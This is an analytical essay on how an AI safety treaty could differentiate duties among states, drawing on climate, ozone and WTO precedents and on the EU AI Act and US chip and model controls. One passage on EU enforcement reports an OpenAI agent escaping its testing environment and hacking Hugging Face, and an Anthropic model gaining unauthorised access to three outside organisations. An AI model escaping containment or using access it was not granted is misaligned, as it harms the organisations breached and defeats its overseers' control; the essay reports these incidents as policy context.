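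The United States, historically the largest emitter, has mostly withdrawn from the climate treaties. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, under the notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The federal government sent no delegation to COP31 in Antalya, the Turkish news site Haberler reported in *ABD federal hükümeti COP31'e katılmıyor* (2026). As of December 2026 the United States is still a party to the 1992 climate convention, but a later notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date it leaves. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to the agreement.

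The two US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement weaken the usual lesson of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, that the United States stays out when developing countries are exempt. Under Paris, China made a pledge as other countries did, and the United States could set its own target at any level. Removing the exemption answered one American objection, but some US administrations did not want a climate treaty on any terms. The United States could likewise leave an AI treaty if one of its political parties came to see it as the other's project.

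### Is there a historical debt for AI?

Civil-society groups already want governments to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI. In climate law, the case for that principle starts from how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Much of what a coal plant emitted in 1900 is still there, so researchers can calculate each country's share of the warming.

Past AI training leaves no stock of damage comparable to past carbon emissions. A model trained in 2023 and since retired does not make a catastrophe in 2027 more likely in the way that old carbon makes a heatwave more likely. Some things do persist, such as published methods that others build on, open-weight models that nobody can recall, and the habit of racing, but nobody can express these in a common unit. Counting published research and released models against the leaders would also penalise them for the sharing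 that lagging states ask for.

Lagging states have a better argument based on what the leaders have already gained. American and Chinese companies trained their early models without licences or inspections, partly on text and images made by people all over the world. That supports asking the leaders for money or access. It does little to settle who should accept inspections, because the risk a country poses to others depends on what its developers are building now.

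Capability is a better basis for differentiating obligations, provided treaty writers separate the ability to build frontier AI from the ability to pay. Norway and Qatar, for example, are wealthy but cannot build frontier AI. Climate negotiators put technical and financial capability under one heading, "developed", and have argued ever since about states whose circumstances have changed. An AI treaty could require testing and inspection for training runs above a compute threshold, and base contributions to a common fund on national income. China, which is a developing country in both ozone and climate law, would then face the full safety duties without negotiators having to settle whether it is a developed country.

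A compute threshold also avoids the dispute among climate negotiators over whether a country's obligations should depend on its contribution to the problem or its capability to address it. A developer that completes a very large training run both creates the risk and shows that it has the money and expertise to manage it. A poor country, by contrast, can emit a lot of greenhouse gas while lacking the means to stop.

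The objection to the Court's approach also applies here. If lagging states base their claim to support on the leaders' present wealth, the leaders can treat that support as aid and cut it. Besides fixed amounts and dates, an AI treaty would need a rule like the Montreal Protocol's that protects a state from penalties when promised help does not arrive. The rule should excuse late paperwork and unfinished inspectorates, but not an undeclared training run, since a state needs no foreign money to report a run.

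### What a Montreal-style fund would buy

The ozone fund was affordable because it paid only for compliance. Most lagging states would have modest compliance costs under an AI treaty. They would need a register of large data centres, a few inspectors, people who can evaluate the models their governments buy, and some computing time for testing. At the ozone fund's average of under half a million dollars a project, donors could support this work in a hundred countries for less than $200 million a year.

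The $175.2 million that the ozone fund collects each year would not compensate any state for giving up frontier AI. At $30,000 a chip, it would buy about 5,800 chips, too few to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in four months. Sending chips to a close rival could also undermine the agreement, as Gan showed with a model.

The Montreal Protocol's donors never had to make up for a lost capability, because countries that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators. Existing or smaller AI models may be an adequate substitute for frontier models if a government mainly wants better hospitals and tax offices, but they probably would not satisfy a state that wants its own AI industry. A compliance fund should not be presented as making up that difference.

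A fund that pays states to stop an activity can also encourage them to start it. The ozone fund's committee refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, so that nobody would build one to collect the money. An AI fund would need a similar rule against paying states to cancel planned training runs, since announcing a plan takes almost no money or effort.

The ozone fund is also small enough that no finance minister needs to cut it, which makes it much easier for donors to keep paying. Recent public climate finance was about $40 billion a year, over two hundred times what donors now pay into the ozone fund. Donors have refilled the fund every three years since 1991, and according to IISD they were due to negotiate the 2027–2029 amount in November 2026.

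### Why self-set pledges suit catastrophic risk badly

The Paris Agreement got almost two hundred states to take part by letting each choose its own target. An AI regime mainly needs the United States and China to make sacrifices, and letting states choose their own targets is least useful for that. The Paris model still appeals to AI diplomats because governments will sign it, and its supporters could fairly say that a weak agreement that includes Washington and Beijing is better than a strict one without them.

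Climate harm also grows gradually, so if one country in five refuses to cut emissions, the world loses roughly that country's share of the reduction. Catastrophic risk from AI depends much more on the least careful developer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 10% chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, and that strict safeguards reduce this to 1%. Without safeguards, the combined risk is about 41%. If all five adopt them, it is 5%. If only four do, it is 13.5%, nearly three times as high, and most of that risk comes from the one that refused. Partial compliance still helps a lot in this example, but it would help less if the fifth developer used the others' restraint to catch up, as the follower does in Gan's model.

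Climate pledges are also meant to improve with practice, as governments find every five years that their plans fall short and try again. At its recent pace, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow almost 400-fold in five years, so a safety pledge could be obsolete long before its first review. If an AI catastrophe revealed that a government's pledge was too weak, that government might not get a second attempt.

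Self-set pledges could still work for the parts of an AI treaty where failure is tolerable, such as each state's plan for training regulators or using AI in public services. Leading states' support for others should not be self-set. Parties to the Montreal Protocol jointly negotiate the ozone fund's total and divide it by an agreed scale, whereas climate donors each announce their own amounts, and those pledges fell by 70%.

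## Lighter duties for developing countries in world trade law

Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decides for itself whether it is a developing country, and those that say they are can claim special and differential treatment. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) cites a British count that more than three-quarters of the 166 members have access to this treatment. The WTO keeps no list of developed countries like the one climate negotiators drew up in 1992 and then found very hard to change.

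### Equal treatment and the exceptions to it

Trade law starts from the rule that a member must give every other member the best terms it gives to any of them, which lawyers call "most favoured nation" treatment. If Brazil cut its tariff on Japanese cars from 35% to 20%, it would also have to charge 20% on Korean and German cars, even if Korea and Germany offered nothing in return. Members can give each other better terms if they sign a trade agreement that covers substantially all the trade between them.

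In 1979, the members of the WTO's predecessor adopted the Enabling Clause, which gave developing countries their own exception to the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. It lets rich countries charge lower tariffs on developing countries' goods than on each other's, and it lets developing countries give each other preferences. Rich countries also agreed not to expect equal concessions in return. The United States (2025) complained in a paper on WTO reform that the clause "eliminated the MFN principle" for these countries. That overstates its effect, because no rich country has to offer any preferences. The United States dropped India from its own scheme in June 2019, and Congress let the scheme lapse at the end of 2020.

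The Enabling Clause also says that developing countries expect to take on more duties as their economies progress. This is a graduation rule in principle, but the clause sets no test or date for graduation and appoints no one to apply the rule.

Donor countries may not choose freely which developing countries get trade preferences, though. The European Union once gave extra preferences to twelve named countries to help them fight the drug trade, and India complained that it was left out. In 2004 the WTO's appeal judges held that a donor may treat developing countries differently if it uses objective criteria open to every country with the same need. The EU's list failed this test because it was closed to other countries.

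The other exceptions are in the WTO agreements, which contain 157 special provisions by the WTO Secretariat's count. Some set weaker obligations. In the 1994 agriculture deal, for example, developed members promised to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36% over six years, developing members promised 24% over ten years, and the poorest promised no cuts. Others give developing countries more flexibility. Kelley Drye's *Developing Country Status Up for Debate at WTO* cites a rule that lets them keep emergency import restrictions for two additional years.

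Extra time to comply can turn into a lasting exemption. The least-developed countries originally had until 2006 to protect patents and copyrights in full. WTO members have extended that deadline three times, most recently to July 2034.

Among the special provisions for developing countries, promises of help are usually the vaguest. WTO members created a Monitoring Mechanism in 2013 to review how well the special provisions work, but no member has ever submitted one for review. The United States concludes that the mechanism was unnecessary. But the mechanism can only make recommendations, so a country with a complaint had little to gain from using it.

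### Who decides which countries are developing

The WTO has no definition of a developing country. According to the WTO, members announce their own status, and other members can challenge their use of particular provisions. Least-developed countries are the exception, because the United Nations selects them by income, health and education, and economic and environmental vulnerability. UN experts review the group every three years, and some countries have left it.

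The Financial Express reported an older tally in which 89 members called themselves developing, in addition to 36 least-developed members. The richest of the 89 were Qatar, Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Letting members decide for themselves whether they are developing is unusual, according to *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*, a blog article by political scientists in The Loop, since other global regimes use social and economic criteria.

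Developing-country status gives a country less than the name suggests, because members that joined the World Trade Organization after 1995 each had to negotiate their own terms. When China joined in 2001, it accepted a limit on ordinary farm subsidies of 8.5% of the value of production, between the 5% limit for developed members and the 10% limit for developing members.

### The American objections

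The United States' *An Undifferentiated WTO* (2019) used statistics to argue against letting members declare themselves developing countries. Between 1995 and 2016, income per person in China rose from $2,530 to $14,354 after adjusting for prices, while sub-Saharan Africa's reached only $3,387. Over the same period China, which called itself a developing country throughout, went from the thirteenth-largest exporter of high-technology goods to the largest.

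Washington proposed that a member should give up special treatment in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four tests:

- It belongs to the OECD or has applied to join.
- It belongs to the G20.
- The World Bank classes it as a high-income country.
- It accounts for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods.

The tests are crude, since India would lose special treatment for belonging to the G20 even though its average income is far below China's. But the United States also has an argument that doesn't depend on the tests. When large exporters can claim the same exemptions as small poor countries, other members have little reason to accept strict rules, so negotiations produce weak rules or none. The small poor countries lose too, because an exemption helps them more if their larger competitors don't have it.

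*The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (Raja 2019) reports that China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied in February 2019 that self-declaration was the most suitable approach for the WTO. They pointed to the remaining gaps in income per person and argued that rich countries had written exemptions for themselves, above all the right to keep paying large farm subsidies. By their figures, American support came to about $60,000 per farmer and India's to $227. Their complaint about rich countries' own double standard is fair, but it is a better argument for cutting American subsidies than for letting Singapore choose its own status.

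Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica then gave up special treatment in new negotiations but kept their status as developing countries. Brazil did so in March 2019 in exchange for US support for its bid to join the OECD.

### China's pledge and the talks since

On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, according to China Daily's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025). The pledge did not change China's rights under existing agreements, and Li said China would keep defending other developing countries' right to ask for special treatment, as the Third World Network reported. China still calls itself a developing country.

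*China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, concluded that China can no longer demand lighter duties in new agreements. The United States responded that China's pledge is conditional and leaves out certain provisions. Both can be right, since a premier's announcement is weaker than a rule. China made the pledge 24 years after joining the WTO, and no procedure required it to do so.

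Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and failed to agree on reform. The conference ended without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The Geneva Graduate Institute's *14th WTO Ministerial Conference* reports that American officials blamed the WTO's troubles on letting members declare themselves developing countries, while China warned that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. A draft declaration on reform covered special treatment but left any recommendations to the next conference, due in 2028.

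The talks have barely moved since. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported that most members rejected any change to self-declaration at meetings around the start of July. He relied on unnamed diplomats and wrote for a news service sympathetic to developing countries, but Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), whose writers do not share that leaning, also found that members had not narrowed their differences.

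Members did agree on smaller matters that did not require them to settle which countries are developing. In Yaoundé they adopted a decision on how to apply the special provisions in the agreements on food safety and on technical standards. In July they adopted another on technology transfer to the least-developed countries, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026).

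### Whether the exceptions helped

Lower tariffs in rich countries seem to have raised poor countries' exports. Andrew Rose, in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), studied 175 countries over about fifty years with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from their size and distance. Trade was about twice what the model predicted where a rich country gave a developing one tariff preferences. A doubling seems too large an effect for such modest tariff cuts, and rich countries may have given preferences to countries they already traded with.

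*Trade Growth under the African Growth and Opportunity Act* (Frazer and Van Biesebroeck, 2010) has a tighter design. The American law removed duties on some products from some African countries, which allowed a comparison of covered products with uncovered ones, and eligible countries with others, before and after 2000. Imports of the covered goods rose, most clearly for clothing, and the rise was largest where the old tariff had been high. African exports of the same goods to Europe did not fall, so the increase was new trade rather than trade diverted from Europe.

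The evidence on excusing developing countries from making commitments is less favourable. *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (Subramanian and Wei, 2007) also used a gravity model and estimated that the WTO and its predecessor had raised world trade by about 120%. Most of the gain went to industrial countries, which had exchanged tariff cuts with each other. Trade grew more when both partners had opened their markets than when only one had.

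Özden and Reinhardt (2005) followed 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000 in *The Perversity of Preferences* and found that those that lost their US trade preferences went on to adopt more open trade policies than those that kept them. In *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, Tang and Wei (2009) found that joining the WTO raised incomes only where existing members had demanded rigorous reforms, and that the commitments helped most in badly governed countries.

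Defenders of special treatment have good replies. The United States took preferences away from successful exporters such as South Korea and Singapore, which might have opened their markets anyway, although Özden and Reinhardt tried to correct for this. A government willing to accept hard entry terms may already have wanted reform. Rich countries kept high barriers on farm goods and clothing for decades, so developing countries would have gained less from bargaining than industrial countries did. The economist Ha-Joon Chang adds, in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), that today's rich countries used tariffs themselves while industrialising.

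On balance, the trade record supports generous help for lagging states more than open-ended exemptions. This lesson applies only partly to AI, because a country that cuts its tariffs helps its own consumers, while one that inspects a foreign company's data centre mostly protects people in other countries.

### Sorting duties instead of countries

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which WTO members concluded in 2013 and which took effect in February 2017, covers customs procedures. Its duties include publishing import rules, accepting electronic documents and releasing perishable goods quickly. Developed members had to meet all of these duties immediately, while each developing or least-developed member sorted them into three classes for itself.

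| Class | When the duty starts | Who sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for least-developed members | The agreement |
| Category B | After a transition period | The member |
| Category C | After a transition period, once the member has received help | The member, after arranging help with donors |

The dates are binding, but members can get more time. A developing member that expects to miss a date must warn the committee in charge at least 120 days ahead, and it then gets up to 18 more months automatically. Least-developed members can give shorter notice and get up to three years. A member can also move a measure from Category B to Category C if it finds that it needs help. If it still lacks the capacity, five independent experts examine the case, and the member doesn't have to carry out the measure until it has the capacity.

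Members have sorted their duties very differently. One member put 15% of its duties in Category A, 42% in B and 37% in C (WTO TFA Database, 2025). Another put 64% in A and 26% in C (WTO TFA Database, 2026). China put nearly all of its duties in A and none in C.

An early count in tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement* found that developing members had carried out 59.1% of their commitments and least-developed members 21.6%. By March 2026 the two groups together had carried out 83.7%, and 162 of the 166 WTO members had ratified the agreement, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Total number of TFA ratifications stands at 162* (2026). Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* reported that the WTO Secretariat had counted 23 members that carried out about 160 measures ahead of schedule.

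These rates are based solely on members' notifications, so they show which duties have fallen due, and practice at the border may differ. WTO economists estimated in 2023 that the agreement had raised trade by about $230 billion, with a 17% rise in the least-developed countries' farm exports.

The promised help is the weak part of the Trade Facilitation Agreement. In 2025 the WTO's facility for the agreement approved only six of 13 eligible applications for grants to carry out measures, and because its budget is tight, it is mostly managing existing grants in 2026, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. About a third of all Category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030. Because a member without the capacity doesn't have to comply, a shortage of donor money delays the duty itself.

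Governments could put every duty in Category C and wait, but they put some in Category A mainly because quicker customs help their own traders and tax collectors. Letting states sort their own duties works when the state that delays bears most of the harm from the delay.

### Why self-declared status would fail for frontier AI

If an AI treaty let states declare themselves developing countries, as the WTO does, China could claim the lighter safety duties while its companies trained frontier models. Even if China gave up that claim, as it has for new trade deals, it could do so on its own terms and keep any special treatment it had under earlier agreements.

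In trade, a wrongly exempt exporter takes some business from everyone else, and other members can respond by withholding concessions. But a single wrongly exempt frontier developer could cause a catastrophe, which withholding concessions afterwards would not remedy. It would matter very little if a hundred states with no large data centres had also declared themselves developing.

Washington's four tests would also suit AI poorly, because they would put full duties on Norway and Costa Rica, which train no frontier models, and none on a poor country where a foreign company had built an enormous data centre. The United States itself suggests setting extra criteria for agreements where the main producers are poorer countries, since nobody will accept limits that the main producers escape. For AI, the extra criterion could be a compute threshold.

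### Three AI duties in three classes

The three customs classes adapt better to AI. Suppose a safety treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028, and one member is a middle-income state with no frontier developer, a small cybersecurity team and a few commercial data centres. The treaty requires members to report serious AI incidents, test the models that public services use, and inspect any data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Two of these duties are easier to meet in stages.

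| Duty | What the state already has | Class and date | If the state is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within a week | A cybersecurity team that takes reports from banks | A, January 2028 | Ordinary breach |
| Buy only models that another member's institute has tested | A procurement office that needs new rules | B, January 2030 | One extension of 18 months |
| Test those models in local languages | No evaluators and no computing time | C, January 2032 | The duty waits for the help, and the state keeps buying tested models |
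| Register every large data centre | The electricity company's records | A, January 2028 | Ordinary breach |
| Inspect data centres above the limit | No inspectors | C, January 2033 | The treaty body's inspectors do it |

The register is cheap because ten thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling and networking, and an electricity company knows who its customers of that size are. Ten testers and inspectors at $40,000 a year each would add $400,000 a year.

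States may neglect incident reporting, even though it looks like the safest duty to put in Category A. WTO members must report their subsidies every two years, but by late 2025 two-thirds of them (113) had not filed that year's report, and about half had not filed the previous two. A missing AI incident report would be even harder to interpret, since a state that reports nothing may have had no incidents. The treaty could require a yearly statement even when there is nothing to report, so that a missing one is clearly a breach.

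The United States wants measures that members fail to report to the WTO to be treated worse than reported ones, once members have had a chance to correct the omission. An AI treaty could also give states a chance to correct omissions, but it should choose the penalty carefully. Suspending the vote of a state that still fails to report would be safer than cutting it off from other countries' incident reports, which would leave its hospitals using software that others know to be faulty.

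Self-sorting, in which each state chooses when its duties start, fails for inspections. A state has a reason to make an early start on testing the models its hospitals use, because the tests protect its own patients, but it has a reason to put off inspecting a foreign company's data centre, because inspections might drive the investor away. One member's Category C dates in the customs agreement run to December 2040, according to its record in the WTO TFA Database (2026). If an AI treaty allowed dates that late for inspections, a company could move its training to a host with twelve years of no inspections.

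In the example, the treaty body's inspectors fill this gap. The state still has until 2033 to train its own inspectors, but if a company wants to switch on a site above the limit before then, the treaty body's inspectors visit first. By signing, the state would agree to admit them. Some governments would object to foreign inspectors on principle, as Brazil and Egypt do in the nuclear regime, though here a government would receive them only if it chose to host a very large site.

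Under the customs agreement, a member had to call itself developing before it could sort its obligations into the three categories. An AI treaty should not copy this requirement, and could open the categories to every state with no site above the limit. Norway, for example, could then use Categories A and B and pay for its own evaluators.

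## AI rules that already treat countries or developers unequally

Governments have written AI rules that treat countries and developers unequally without a treaty. The European Union puts extra duties on any company that offers Europeans a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In January 2025 the United States sorted countries into three groups to regulate chip sales, dropped the scheme four months later, and in 2026 applied export controls to AI models themselves. The European rule depends on what a developer has built, while the American rules depend mainly on where a customer is, so the reactions to them are the best available evidence on whether a threshold or a list of countries causes less resentment.

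### The European line at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. Downloads and cloud access both count, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's duties grow with the size of the model.

| Model | What its provider owes |
|---|---|
| Generates language, images or video and took more than about 10^23 operations to train | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and a representative in the EU if the company is foreign |
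| The same, under a free and open-source licence | The copyright policy and the training-data summary |
| Took more than 10^25 operations, open-source or not | All the general duties, plus tests for dangerous behaviour, steps to reduce the risks, reports of serious incidents, and protection against theft |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission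 must revise the threshold when technical progress requires it, but it was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

General-purpose AI models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. This grace period is temporary, unlike the permanent privilege that the NPT's cut-off date gave five states.

When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 training operations in December 2023, nearly all the companies it covered were American. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably meet the threshold, in a list that ends around mid-2025. Those from 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, are all American. Later entries include four Chinese models, two from the French company Mistral AI and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. American firms account for 26 of the 33, but the threshold now also covers companies from other countries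 without amendment.

Compute estimates are rough near the threshold. Where Epoch AI inferred training compute from test scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. That would make the rule look more anti-American, because the only two models on the list estimated to exceed 10^26 are American: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3. The present threshold will cover many more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

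### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, spent the first year helping companies comply and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict them on the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

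The office is small for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. The Commission announced 38 more people for the office that week. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) describes their job as monitoring companies "from the new firms to the American and Chinese tech titans". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The office also depends on what companies tell it, and Ansari notes that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

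The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests came after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and after an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

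OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), in which the specialist site Bot Mutiny relayed a Euronews report. One likely reason is that most of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, while these incidents happened during testing. A treaty whose duties began with the training run would be less open to that argument.

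*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The enforcement steps made public by early December were all requests for information, so it is too early to know whether the Commission would take a leading American model off the market.

### The complaint that Europe targets American firms

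American officials objected to the EU's approach a year before the AI Office could fine anyone. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which put some pressure on companies to sign. But Meta refused, saying that Europe was going the wrong way on AI (Kroet, 2025). xAI accepted only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach" (TechInformed).

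Nagrath (2026), *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that American firms carry most of the Act's compliance costs and risk of fines because they are the EU's leading suppliers of AI, and that this could weaken them against China. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, published the paper. Nagrath is right that American firms carry most of the costs, but they would also face most of the duties under a neutral treaty.

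The complaint is stronger when it concerns China. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an audit by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, among those that had published the required training-data summaries. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei had all recently released models, but the researchers found no summaries from them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but no Chinese developer. The audit covered a duty that applies to all general-purpose models, and the researchers may have missed some summaries, since even American ones were hard to find. Still, if the AI Office gets answers only from companies with a lot to lose in Europe, a neutrally worded rule will burden American firms more than their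 closest rivals.

The United States has also used computing thresholds to decide which developers to regulate. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, puts safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration's objection to the EU's rules was therefore partly an objection to regulating AI companies at all.

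Trade disputes make the complaint still harder to interpret. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation of Europe's digital markets and digital services laws, though not the AI Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Trump then announced an investigation over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. A government already fighting Brussels over those fines has reason to attack the AI Act too, however well the Act is designed.

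### Few other governments have followed

Under the definitions used here, the EU is a lagging jurisdiction. Outside estimates suggest that Mistral, its most prominent developer, has trained its models with fewer than 10^26 operations. With the systemic-risk rules, a lagging jurisdiction is thus putting heavier duties on companies from leading states. The EU can do this because those companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people.

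In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined whether other jurisdictions without a frontier developer have done the same. Their sample includes the EU itself, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They read the original laws, guidelines and strategies up to 30 July 2026 and recorded individual provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding.

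Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and most bodies that evaluate models cannot act on their findings. Binding duties fall on businesses that use or sell AI systems, and local regulators already supervise these businesses for other reasons. Bans target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for someone to misuse it.

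Schwab and colleagues write that these governments have to regulate models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. Kenya and Nigeria are nonetheless drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample. But Kenya would have much less leverage over a developer than the EU has. A treaty would help most here, because a company would find it hard to abandon a hundred small markets that all applied the same rule.

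The count probably understates what governments are doing. The researchers left out voluntary agreements with companies, as well as defence and national security, where documents are often secret. They also chose countries partly by which languages they could read. They used AI tools for much of the extraction, although outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether Europe's rules already protect people elsewhere. On one view, a developer can give European customers full paperwork and everyone else the minimum, since the model is the same everywhere. On the other, the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, a user in Lagos benefits from tests the EU required, and Nigeria has less reason to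 pay for its own.

### Three groups of chip buyers

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule set how many advanced AI chips each country could buy.

| Group | Who was in it | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | No limit |
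| Middle | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Bottom | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost nothing, because officials would presume refusal |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year did not count towards the national cap, which protected universities and hospitals. A company from a middle country that met strict security standards could buy up to about 320,000 over two years. Governments that signed a technology agreement with the United States could double their cap to 100,000.

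American cloud companies could get permission to build data centres in the middle countries without using up those countries' caps. To qualify, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle country. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models.

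The cap took no account of population, so India had the same allowance as Luxembourg. The cap was generous by the standards of early 2025 but would soon have become tight. At a third of their full speed, 50,000 H100s would need more than ten months to repeat the training of Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A middle country that relied on its national allowance would therefore have stayed near the frontier of early 2025 until the end of 2027. In the terms used earlier, the cap was a prohibition on the weak rather than a heavier duty on the strong.

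The rule split the EU, with ten members in the top group and seventeen in the middle. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest. Poland's government protested at being placed below Germany. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and the trade association for American chipmakers objected that the government had rushed it out without consulting them. Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. In February 2025 Microsoft made a similar argument on behalf of the middle countries and urged the new administration to lift their caps.

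These companies had sales at stake, so their predictions about China deserve some skepticism. Anthropic, which buys and rents chips and has foreign rivals, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have harmed American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia, one of those countries, that day. The caps never limited any purchases, so all the reactions were to the country list and the size of the caps.

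Poland and India went back to buying chips without a licence. China and the Gulf states still needed one under older rules, and the US government negotiated with them separately. In May 2025 it agreed to a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates promised to pay for American data centres at least as large as its own. That November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. In January 2026 the department began to consider sales to China of the H200, a faster successor to the H100, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

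Deals with states that could offer money or a large market replaced a published cap. Ghana and Nepal regained their freedom to buy but had little to bargain with if they wanted more. China's treatment resembles India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules, since Washington relaxed a restriction for a state too important to exclude. It is also a worse precedent for safety, because the buyers gave mostly investment and revenue in return.

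### When Washington decides who can use a model

In 2026 the US government began to restrict access to the models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

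An executive order that same month called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that the result works like a licensing system. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details of the arrangement, which would make it hard for foreign governments to judge.

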